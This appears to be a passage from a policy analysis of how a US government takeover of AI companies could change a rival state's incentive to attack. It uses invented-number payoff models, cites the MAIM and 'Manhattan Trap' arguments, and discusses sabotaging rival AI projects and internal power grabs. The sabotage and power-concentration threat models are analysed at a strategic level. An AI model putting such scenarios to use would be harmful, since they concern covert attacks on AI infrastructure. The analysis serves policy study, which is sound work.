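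Her historical evidence comes from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Those crises show that ambiguity can be dangerous, but none led to open war between the two powers. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is so hard to measure that two governments could each believe they were ahead, or one could enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks. Both might then fight because each expected to win, even if neither was planning for the worst.

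Kreps proposes faster development with enough transparency for governments to follow one another's progress, such as through published test results and data on computing power. Miles Brundage, another contributor, replies in effect that speed is dangerous because racing companies cut corners on safety and security. Faster development would also give a rival government less time to learn how firmly the home government controls its companies.

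Kreps's view differs from the calming argument partly because the two concern different unknowns. Her measures would show a rival what companies could do but reveal very little about what their government could make them do. If a rival had underestimated the American lead, better information would increase its fears, and its doubts about Washington's control would have to offset those greater fears. A rival might also be sure that Washington lacked control and still misjudge the technology badly.

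The calming argument also assumes that leaders average over the possibilities, while Kreps's account assumes that they plan for the worst. The Bush administration came close to assuming the worst about Iraq but did not act on its fears about North Korea. Leaders may therefore plan for the worst mainly when they think they could bear the consequences of acting on it.

### When each effect should be stronger

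The formula c ÷ V suggests that doubt discourages some attacks much more than others. The table below uses invented figures and assumes that each action would succeed. It sets the rival's loss at 100 if the home government used the lead against it.

| Action by the rival | Cost to the rival | Probability of the loss above which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage that it can deny | 1 | 1% |
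| Open strike followed by a limited war | 30 | 30% |
| Attack followed by nuclear war | 100 or more | Never |

If a public dispute lowered the rival's estimate of the probability of government control from 50 to 10 per cent, the rival would no longer have reason for an open strike but would still have reason for sabotage. Mueller makes the related point, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that some attacks on AI projects would need so few resources that a state might try them even with little chance of success. Doubt about control therefore protects much better against war than against sabotage, unless the rival expects sabotage to lead to war.

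The effect of doubt about Washington's control also depends on what the rival believed before. Doubt lowers the fears of a government that had assumed Washington could use everything its companies built, as the military researchers in Xiao's study seem to have assumed. But it raises the fears of a government that had thought of AI companies as ordinary businesses until it learned that one of them had engineers inside the NSA.

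The effect of doubt also depends on time. Doubt should encourage patience when AI improves steadily, rivals are only months behind and the home government's dealings with companies come to light quickly. But it should encourage an early attack when a company seems close to a sudden breakthrough that its government could take over within days, because the rival could not expect to find out who controlled the technology before the chance to attack had passed.

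In late 2026 these conditions mostly favour waiting over open war. The best Chinese models are only months behind, the United States has a secure nuclear force, and its courts and newspapers have exposed many of the limits on Washington's control. A crisis over Taiwan could change this without any advance in AI. Beijing might already expect war, and so think it had less to lose by attacking American data centres. It would also have good reason to think Washington was about to demand everything its companies had.

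## Why governments are pressed to take over AI companies

A rival's doubts about Washington's control over AI companies would matter less if Washington took the companies over, which it could do gradually. The Cairo Review expects the US government to demand information first, then a say over risky releases, and then guaranteed access and secure facilities for military and intelligence work. Government ownership would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis struck. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) similarly predicts that officials will add controls one after another as their worries about national security grow, until regulation is hard to tell from nationalization.

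### From reporting duties to nationalization

| Form of control | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Knowledge of what companies are building |
| Assured access | Use of the models, on terms the company cannot withdraw in a crisis |
| Equity stake | A share of the profits, and sometimes votes |
| Single state-directed project | Power over what companies build and when |
| Full nationalization | Ownership of the company and its commercial business |

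President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. Cheng and Katzke suggest a stronger version in which officials would work permanently inside AI companies, as government inspectors do at nuclear power plants. Reporting mainly helps with the first of the five steps between a breakthrough and its use, learning that the breakthrough exists. Assured access helps with the next two, getting the model and having the authority to use it.

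Equity stakes are hard to place in this order, because a shareholder does not automatically get to use what the company makes. In August 2025 the US government bought 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel and became its largest shareholder, as Klaassen recounts in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026). The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. If it owned a tenth of an AI company on similar terms, it might have less say over the company's models than a customer with a well-written contract.

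A state-directed project would give officials power over models that have not been built yet. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which reports a 2025 forecasting workshop, sets two conditions for such a project. The government must decide when developers start and stop building the model, and it must receive the finished model to use as it sees fit. The companies involved can remain privately owned.

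Full nationalization would also let officials appoint the managers and end sales to civilians. For military purposes, this offers little that a state-directed project doesn't, and it gives engineers another reason to leave.

### What pushes officials towards more control

The most familiar reason is fear that another country will take the lead in AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) warns that the United States may have only three years to act and argues that it should be ready to nationalize companies if necessary.

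A government that fears falling behind China needs faster progress, but taking over the leading companies might slow them down. Four of the workshop's 11 participants pointed out that government laboratories are far behind companies in computing power and especially in talent. Fear of China is therefore a better argument for paying companies or coordinating their work than for seizing them. This argument is also weaker while American models remain ahead.

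**Military dependence** could grow even if the American lead were secure. Once commanders rely on a model to choose targets or defend networks, the company that supplies it can disrupt operations by withdrawing it. The Cairo Review predicts that a government in this position will demand assured access and the power to override the company's restrictions. The Pentagon was slow to replace Claude, but it found other suppliers. Dependence on AI therefore creates less pressure for a takeover when other companies can supply comparable models.

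Weak security at companies is another reason for governments to step in. If foreign spies steal a model's weights, the country loses its lead even if the government is on good terms with the developer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) ranks a national project as the most secure, a project shared among allies second, and a company's own project last.

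The US government's security record is a reason to doubt that ranking. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) points out that hackers broke into the Department of Energy's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025, foreign hackers breached a plant that makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. In any case, the government could help companies guard their models without owning or directing the companies.

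Officials may also distrust private power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the government may need to centralize AI development to keep control of society and its monopoly on violence. Some company leaders share part of this concern. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, though he was arguing for regulation, not state ownership.

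A takeover would move power to a few officials, so the danger of concentrated power would remain. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a government project prepare for "internal power grabs", theft of its models, and threats of military action from abroad.

### A domestic case of "better now than later"

A government might also take over an AI company because it expects its power over the company to shrink. It can now threaten the company with lost contracts and blocked releases. With far better systems, the company might earn enough elsewhere to do without the contracts. The government might by then depend on those systems to protect its own networks, so it would have more to lose from a dispute.

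In that case, the government would resemble the declining state in window theory. This is an inference, because scholars developed the theory to explain wars between states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* supports one premise, that advanced AI could threaten a government's control of its own society, but it does not show that officials would respond with an early takeover.

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument requires. Suppose that full use of a company's AI would be worth 1 to the government in each of two periods. The government can get 0.8 in the first period by bargaining, but only 0.3 in the second. If it takes over the company, the government loses 0.1 in the process. The takeover also drives away some staff, so the AI is worth only 0.7 per period afterwards.

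| Government's choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over now | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Bargain in both periods | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Bargain now, take over later | 0.8 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 | 1.4 |

For the government, taking over now is better than bargaining in both periods, but bargaining now and taking over later is better still. Weaker bargaining power therefore justifies an early takeover only if the government also risks losing the ability to take over later. With these numbers, it should wait if it sees more than a two-thirds chance that a takeover will still be possible in the second period.

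The state's power over physical infrastructure suggests that a government takeover of AI companies is likely. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard compares leading AI companies to heavy industry because they control enormous amounts of land, electrical capacity and computing equipment. A company cannot hide a data centre or quickly move it abroad. The Cairo Review adds that companies need the government's help with chips, power, building permits and access to foreign markets. They may depend on the state more as they build more.

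Unlike a rising state, a company can make a believable promise by signing a contract that courts will enforce. Its promises become worthless only if it grows strong enough to defy the courts and the police, which would take much more than a profitable AI model.

Better AI might make a later takeover easier. Resignations by engineers can do less damage if AI systems already do most of the engineers' work. If a takeover in the second period left the AI worth 0.9 instead of 0.7, the government should wait even if its chance of still being able to take over were only a little above 40 per cent.

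Controlling chips and electricity mainly lets a government stop a company. Officials could cut off a data centre's electricity, but they would lose access to its models and might damage businesses and agencies that relied on them. A company could also put much of its computing power in other countries. The case for acting early is therefore strongest when a government wants to use a company's systems, depends on them too heavily to switch them off, and has no other supplier. Few of these conditions held in 2026. A frightened government might still wrongly believe that it was running out of time to act, as Van Evera finds that states often do.

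### The Defense Production Act

If the US government wanted central control quickly, it might be able to use the Defense Production Act to get it without buying anything. The act lets the president make companies accept contracts that national defence requires and put those contracts ahead of other work. It also lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials, services and facilities.

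Hastings-Woodhouse explains that officials might combine these powers by first ordering a leading company to build a model for the government, then reserving most of the available computing power for the project. Other companies would be unable to train competing models. The result could be much like nationalization, even though no shares would change hands.

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act seems to allow this, though experts dispute whether it would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Earlier uses were more modest. The government used the act to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic and later to build up domestic supplies of strategic minerals. Biden used it in a 2023 order to collect information from AI companies.

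The Defense Production Act would probably work better for obtaining an existing model or computing power than for making a company invent something. An order for more ventilators specifies a product that the manufacturer understands and an inspector can count. It is much harder to specify an AI breakthrough that nobody has made yet, or to prove that reluctant researchers are not doing their best. Hegseth's threat to use the act against Anthropic concerned an existing model.

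### Public stakes, national champions and a draft bill

In 2026, American politicians discussed public ownership of AI companies mostly as a way to share wealth. President Trump confirmed on June 5 that officials were considering the idea, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund that would give Americans a share of AI companies' profits. White House officials had discussed the plan with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year.

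Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, had proposed that the government take half of each large AI company. Trump said that he and Sanders were not that far apart on economics. The left argues for public ownership partly because, if AI replaces many workers, money that used to go to wages will go to shareholders, and public ownership would return some of it to the public. The left also wants the government to have power over the companies. A 50 per cent stake with full voting rights would let it block decisions that the other owners wanted, while a small donated stake would provide dividends without that power.

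Adam Thierer makes the free-market case against both plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. He regards partial stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" as a "soft" form of nationalization and recommends broad taxes or general regulations instead.

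Thierer's alternatives address the argument about income better than the argument about power. A tax can raise as much money as a dividend, but it leaves a company's owners in charge of what they build. General rules could restrain the owners without making officials choose which companies succeed, but rules alone would not give the armed forces a model that its maker refused to supply.

Klaassen reports that by November 2026 the US government had stakes in 40 companies, in industries such as chips, critical minerals and nuclear energy, and calls these purchases bids for control. The government paid for much of its $8.9 billion Intel stake with grants it had already promised the company. An AI company that accepted public money might face a similar demand for shares. But a government that owned shares would lose money if it damaged the company, so a stake could make officials slower to stop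 a dangerous release.

The "national champions" plan is further from a takeover. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the administration would give this title to more than two dozen companies. The plan aims to help them win foreign customers from Chinese competitors by selling American chips and models as packages. An existing export programme already offers approved groups of companies government advocacy, federal financing and faster reviews of export licences.

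Such help could give Washington more influence, because officials could withdraw it once a company depended on it. But the plan gives the government no say over what companies build. Its list reportedly includes Anthropic, which the Pentagon was still excluding from defence work. The government was evidently not following a single strategy for taking over the industry.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, comes closer to state control. Her office's summary, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI systems. The Foundation for American Innovation says companies would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights on request before deploying a model. The department would also study nationalizing AI companies, though her office's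 summary does not mention this.

Much of this came from an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require the department to develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Companies that refused to take part would pay at least $1 million a day.

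The demand for model weights would matter sooner than the reference to nationalization, which drew attention. A government with a copy of the weights and enough computers could run the model without the company's help. Both bills ask for the weights for testing, so using them against another country would probably require further legal authority, but officials would already have the weights in an emergency.

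### Aschenbrenner's forecast and events since

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would not leave superintelligence to a start-up once they understood its military importance. He expected several hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site, with the government in charge.

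Cheng and Katzke replied two months later that full nationalization was unlikely. Companies such as Microsoft and Google were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built their business plans around AI. They argued that taking over the companies' AI laboratories would reduce competition and provoke enormous legal and political resistance, and that officials could meet most of their security needs in less drastic ways. Aschenbrenner had allowed that companies might join a government project through defence contracts and stay formally private, which narrows the disagreement.

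By December 2026 the US government had become much more involved in AI, as Aschenbrenner expected. It had intervened in the release of leading models, and the NSA had reportedly used one of them. But there was no central project, and the leading companies still competed, worked at their own sites and decided what to train next. One of them was fighting the Pentagon in court. Events so far fit Cheng and Katzke's account better, though the deadline for Aschenbrenner's forecast has not passed.

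The forecasting workshop produced a more cautious estimate. Its six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that Americans built it by 2035. Their average estimate was 34 per cent, with an average 90 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 61 per cent.

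| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Several laboratories under government coordination | 14% |
| One company under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalization of a company partway through the work | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% |

Nationalization and legal compulsion together account for only 7 of the 34 percentage points. Participants expected officials to prefer methods that retained private-sector talent and did not force them to choose a single company. Several also thought the technology might arrive before a slow-moving government could organize a project.

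The group was small, and discussion changed few minds. The estimate also covers only projects that the government directs from the start or takes over partway through. Three participants thought Washington was more likely to acquire a system after a company had finished it. The chance that the government eventually controls the technology is therefore higher than 34 per cent, perhaps much higher.

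### When a company asks for help

The pressure for state involvement can also come from a company. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND crisis exercise that explored this possibility. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the players had to advise the president on how to respond. Exercises in this series last two hours and usually have 10 to 16 players, according to another *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

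The players first received intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. In the second turn they learned that a leading American company believed it had already reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

The players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to test an AI system quickly and judge whether having AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations to speed up American companies. They also considered giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

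A government could support an AI company with public money, electricity and secret data without taking it over, and set conditions in return. A company that needs this aid can hardly refuse to let the government inspect its models, and may also have to guarantee access to them. Aid could therefore give officials much of the control they might otherwise have to demand by law.

Players' recommendations depended heavily on what they thought AGI was and how much time they had. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response and would have bypassed the government's normal procedures to carry it out. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

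The exercise cannot show how likely a takeover is, because RAND wrote the crisis and the players faced no real consequences. Girven, describing the wider series for RAND, says its purpose is preparation, not prediction. But the responses suggest that believing in a short, decisive race could push American officials towards emergency control of AI companies, just as it could push a rival government towards an attack.

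## How a state takeover changes the case for preventive attack

No government has yet taken over a leading AI company, so the evidence on how a rival would respond consists of theoretical models, exercises and analysts' arguments. A takeover might alarm the rival because Washington could then use more of the company's lead, even though the company's AI systems would not immediately change.

In the two-period example, peace is worth 1.7 − 0.7q to the rival and an attack is worth 1.5. When q is 0.2, peace is worth 1.56, so the rival waits. If a takeover raises q to 0.9, peace is worth 1.07, so the rival attacks.

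A q of 0.9 assumes a very successful takeover, with a chance of about 0.98 at each of the five steps between a breakthrough and its use. A less successful takeover could also raise q above the threshold for attack. Suppose the government became certain to learn of the breakthrough, get access to it and have the authority to use it, while its chances of keeping the staff's cooperation and putting the AI to work in time stayed at 0.7 and 0.5. Then q would be 0.35, peace would be worth about 1.46, and the rival would still attack. But if the takeover damaged the company so badly that many engineers resigned and the chance of keeping the staff's cooperation fell to 0.5, q would be only 0.25 and the rival would wait.

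### Waiting for a takeover or attacking before it

If an attack would work as well after the takeover as before it, the rival has no reason to attack early. It can wait to see whether a takeover is announced. If none is, it gets a peace worth 1.56. If one is, it can still attack and get the same 1.5 it would have gotten by attacking early.

However, a takeover could make a later attack much harder. The government might move the best models to guarded sites, stop publishing results and hide which data centres mattered most. Suppose this reduced the rival's chance of winning an immediate war from 0.8 to 0.5. Attacking would then be worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the rival would accept a peace worth 1.07.

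If p is the chance of a state takeover, waiting is worth 1.56 − 0.49p to the rival, which is less than the 1.5 it gets from attacking once p exceeds about 0.12. A one-in-eight chance of a takeover would therefore be enough for the rival to attack a country whose AI companies were still independent.

| Rival's chance of winning a war after the takeover | Its best payoff after the takeover | Chance of a takeover above which it attacks at once |
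|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as before | 1.5, by attacking | It never does |
| 0.75 | 1.4, by attacking | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.07, by keeping the peace | 12% |

The forecasting workshop described earlier put the chance of a government-led American project at 34 per cent, well above the lowest of these thresholds. But that estimate covers the period to 2035, and it also counts loose coordination among companies, which might hide very little from a rival.

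The rival would probably have some time to act after an announcement. IAPS notes that the United States would need a lot of time, effort and money to continue its work in hardened underground data centres or to spread training across many sites. During construction, the rival would know about the takeover and could still reach the computers. It might therefore be most tempted to attack in the months after the announcement. Copying a model's weights to a secure site takes much less time than building such a site, so the rival might lose its chance to steal the model well before it lost its chance to bomb the data centre.

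A gradual takeover might happen without an announcement. If each new contract or emergency power raised q by a few hundredths, q could pass the threshold of 0.29 without any single step looking important. The same IAPS analysis describes how the United States might add computing power in such small amounts that China never saw a clear reason to intervene. A rival that recognized this possibility would have to choose some modest step as its signal to act, and might choose one that meant little.

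Protective measures can also give a rival a reason to attack early. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, partly to deter attacks on it. In the example, resilience deters an attack once the protection is in place, because attacking then yields only 0.9, less than even the worst peace. But a rival that expects the protection to come with a takeover has a reason to strike before either is complete. The danger should be smaller if companies strengthen their defences gradually, for ordinary commercial reasons, before anyone proposes a takeover. Mueller warns in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that private companies may resist such measures, because resilience often makes them less efficient.

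### The Manhattan Trap

Some American advocates of a state project want it to resemble the Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such a project would invite foreign intervention. For the sake of argument, they accept two of the advocates' assumptions: that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first.

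Chinese or Russian leaders who shared these beliefs would see the project as a threat to their state's existence, since a decisive advantage would have to include the power to overcome their nuclear deterrent. They might judge that a limited attack on data centres and chip factories was less dangerous than letting the Americans finish. They would have to attack before the project succeeded, because afterwards they could no longer deter Washington.

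Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which the United States might avoid a preventive attack. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep the project secret, but the project's electricity use, supply chains and researchers' activity would probably reveal it. Or China might think its chances of winning were good enough to make an attack unnecessary, but then the race would have to be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

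Better security would not solve the problem either, because rivals may turn to force if their spies cannot steal the project's research. If they can steal it, rivals will keep pace and the United States will gain little. Strict security would also tend to concentrate the work in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

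The conclusion depends heavily on the first assumption, because rivals have much less reason to attack a state project if Fearon is right that AI would leave nuclear deterrence intact. The argument also applies to a private company if its government could quickly use what the company built, so a takeover changes the degree of danger more than the kind. A takeover rules out the possibility that the company is only pursuing profit, and it may gather the most important work in one place.

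The doubts about secrecy also weaken the case for attacking early. A rival that could follow the project closely from outside would not need to attack just because it suspected Washington was planning a takeover. It could wait until the project existed and decide then, unless the computers were already in buildings hardened enough to survive an attack.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Mazarr explains in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, in this theory, great powers would disable any rival project that threatened to achieve a monopoly on superintelligence, perhaps by secretly degrading its training or physically damaging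 its data centres. Each state would expect this, so none would dare to try for a monopoly.

The theory covers projects that escape control as well as those that succeed, so a reckless company could also provoke sabotage. But the trigger for sabotage is "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", and a national superintelligence project would fit that description much better than a company that sells software to the public. On this reading, a state takeover would make the company's home country a more obvious target.

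IAPS divides the theory into three claims and estimates the probability of each, given the ones before it.

| Claim | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60% |

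Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25 per cent that MAIM would restrain American development. The figures also imply a 42 per cent chance that China would attack successfully enough to cause a serious delay, and a 17 per cent chance that it would do so and the United States would not back down. These are one analyst's rough judgements, and the attacks include cyberattacks as well as bombing. If a takeover raised the first probability to 90 per cent and left the others unchanged, the chance of an attack that caused a serious delay would rise from 42 to 54 per cent.

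Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that the threat is credible. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and nobody could tell when an attack had become necessary. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because both sides could retaliate after a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first.

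AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the theory's proponents admit. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence.

A takeover would weaken two of these objections. There are hundreds of targets partly because several companies build and run their own data centres. If the government moved the most advanced work to one site, a rival would need to attack fewer places. A takeover could also give the rival the signal it lacks. It may be unable to tell how close a model is to superintelligence, but it can read a new law or notice that leading researchers have moved to a military base.

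IAPS argues that a threat can deter without a precise red line, and that a state could show it was serious by starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage. This would leave time to negotiate before any missile strike. However, a government that had just taken over the AI project might find it harder to back down than one whose companies had suffered the damage.

Mazarr objects more broadly that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single breakthrough will make one country dominant. He reports that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the most powerful models. A government with that view would have little reason to attack over a change in who owns American companies.

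But after a takeover, officials in Beijing could reasonably infer that Washington had seen something in the companies' unreleased models that made ordinary contracts seem inadequate. They would then expect a larger shift in power as well as a higher q. If Washington had really acted because of leaks or a company's financial trouble, the inference would be wrong, but Washington might have difficulty proving that this was the reason.

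### What a government in charge could offer

A government that controls its country's AI development can negotiate and accept limits on it, admit inspectors, and stop the work if the other side complies. A private company can offer to do some of this, but it cannot sign a treaty or negotiate for its competitors.

IAPS suggests that if China were worried enough to attack American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI development in exchange for an American slowdown. Each government would then want a reliable way to check that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about such checks. They draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian technology and do not have to examine the rest of a country's economy or armed forces.

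General-purpose AI fails both tests, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them. Such a project would need unusually large data centres, which the state could keep separate from the computers that run everyday military systems. A takeover might help by moving the most dangerous research out of companies that also serve millions of customers. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training across many small sites, could make the project harder to distinguish.

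Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government could restrain its own project. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to approve or block the training of new models. Both staff and leaders could halt work in an emergency, and the project would need to make a positive case that it was safe before each new stage. A separate division would track foreign AI programmes and prepare for negotiations, and another team would develop ways to verify an international agreement, perhaps with controls built into AI chips. The leadership would remain willing to abandon the race if the evidence showed the project could not build AGI safely.

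These measures mainly address safety, and most of them would reassure a rival only if it could see them working. A secret audit would do little to reassure Beijing. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the leadership to plan how to use a decisive advantage without violence and without ending other states' sovereignty, but concedes that this may be impossible.

It is also uncertain whether anyone could hold the project to account. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that competing companies have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, and that a single project would remove this check. Rules could replace it, but a project with enormous power might ignore them. Forethought fears that the few people in control could stage a coup, as do Katzke and Futerman.

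Anthropic's lawsuits in 2026 revealed a great deal about how the Pentagon wanted to use the company's AI. After a full takeover, there might be no independent company left to bring such lawsuits. A rival would then lose one of its best sources of information about the limits on American power, and some of those limits would disappear.

A project shared with allies might be less alarming. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* warns that other states may expect a purely national project to use AI against their security and sovereignty, and argues that fewer would doubt the legitimacy of a project formed by several democracies. Mueller suggests that a group that excluded China might still reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to moderate its behaviour. But Beijing might also see the group as a larger coalition against it.

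Private ownership is not necessarily reassuring either. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely shared blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheaply available to everyone, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it. Liu is one engineer and is worried about unequal access, not war. Still, some people in China would not consider these companies harmless even before a state takeover.

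### Partial control

A government could gain enough power over AI companies to frighten a rival but not enough to make a useful agreement. The next table uses invented values of q to show this risk.

| Situation | q | Value of peace to the rival | Rival's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent companies | 0.20 | 1.56 | Wait |
| Partial control | 0.40 | 1.42 | Attack |
| Full control without limits | 0.90 | 1.07 | Attack |
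| Full control with limits that the rival can verify | 0.25 | 1.53 | Wait |

Partial control is less alarming than full control without limits, but in this example both lead to an attack. Full control is safer only if the government uses it to accept limits and the rival can verify that it keeps to them. The last row assumes that both conditions are already met. A government that took over its companies before it began negotiating would first be in the situation described in the third row, perhaps for years.

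The effect also depends on which powers the government has. The power to stop a company from training or releasing a model barely raises q, but it lets the government keep a promise to slow down. The power to demand the model's weights, or to send engineers to an intelligence agency, raises q without helping the government restrain AI development.

A rival should therefore prefer a home government that can halt its companies but cannot make them work for its armed forces. Strong regulation could achieve this without a change of ownership if it covered training as well as releases. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the NSA's reported use of Mythos showed that the American government had part of each power in 2026, but no law let officials stop a company from training a more powerful system. Washington could therefore cause some of the alarm of a takeover but could not promise the restraint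 that might offset it.

### The home government's own window

The home government has an advantage only until rivals catch up, and a takeover might make it more willing to attack before then. Burdette and Demelash find that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This finding would matter more after a takeover, because the government would control the technology directly.

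Suppose that keeping a monopoly for one more period would be worth 0.5 to the home government, and that sabotaging the rival's AI programme would bring the home government a loss of 0.2. Assume for simplicity that the chance of success equals q. When q is 0.2, the expected gain is 0.1, which is less than the loss. When q is 0.9, the expected gain is 0.45 and sabotage looks worthwhile. The gain and loss are equal when q is 0.4. If the operation might lead to a nuclear war, the loss would far exceed 0.5 and no value of q would justify it.

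A company that sells its models worldwide has less reason to press its advantage in this way. It has no army, and it could lose foreign customers if it helped to attack their governments. Mueller notes, however, that AI companies might even attack their commercial rivals. According to Katzke and Futerman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A company's leaders can therefore favour a strategy that they would not carry out themselves.

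Governments would also have reasons to hold back. IAPS points out that a state could be almost certain to defeat its rivals and still consider the losses too great. A confrontation with China would divert resources from a rapidly growing economy and sacrifice trade, and any surviving Chinese nuclear weapons would endanger American cities. Forethought argues that a larger lead could even calm the leader, which could slow down and work on safety without falling behind. But if officials had justified the takeover as a way to beat China, they might find it politically difficult to slow down once they were ahead.

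The rival would have to guess which of these motives would prevail. If it thought the home government was preparing to sabotage or coerce it, it would fear an imminent attack as well as long-term decline, which would give it a second reason to strike first. Each government might then watch the other for signs that it was preparing to attack, and a takeover would look like one.

### Whether one takeover leads to another

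A rival could respond to a takeover by centralizing its own AI industry instead of attacking. Forethought thinks that an American project might prompt China to create one, and that China might do so faster and more efficiently than the United States. The American lead could then stay the same or shrink. China might also try harder to steal American models, or slow American development by other means, such as a blockade of Taiwan.

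Copying the takeover would be much less damaging than war, but it might not remove the motive for war. If a takeover has raised q to 0.9, the rival must eliminate about two-thirds of the American lead before waiting is worth more than 1.5 again. China's shortage of computing power makes this difficult, though pooling its scattered chips would help. Meanwhile, an American project that pooled the computing power of several companies might increase the lead, unless bureaucracy and the loss of competition slowed it.

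When the American players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise learned of a $200 billion Chinese state programme, they emphasized the need for a framework through which the government and AI companies could work together, rather than simply copying the programme. This suggests that a takeover abroad may lead to closer state involvement at home before nationalization, although players in a two-hour exercise had little time to reorganize an industry.

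Whether the process continues depends partly on how each government understands the race. Katzke and Futerman describe it as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

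RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* considers a less hopeful model, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing no matter what the other does. Trust alone therefore cannot stop them from racing.

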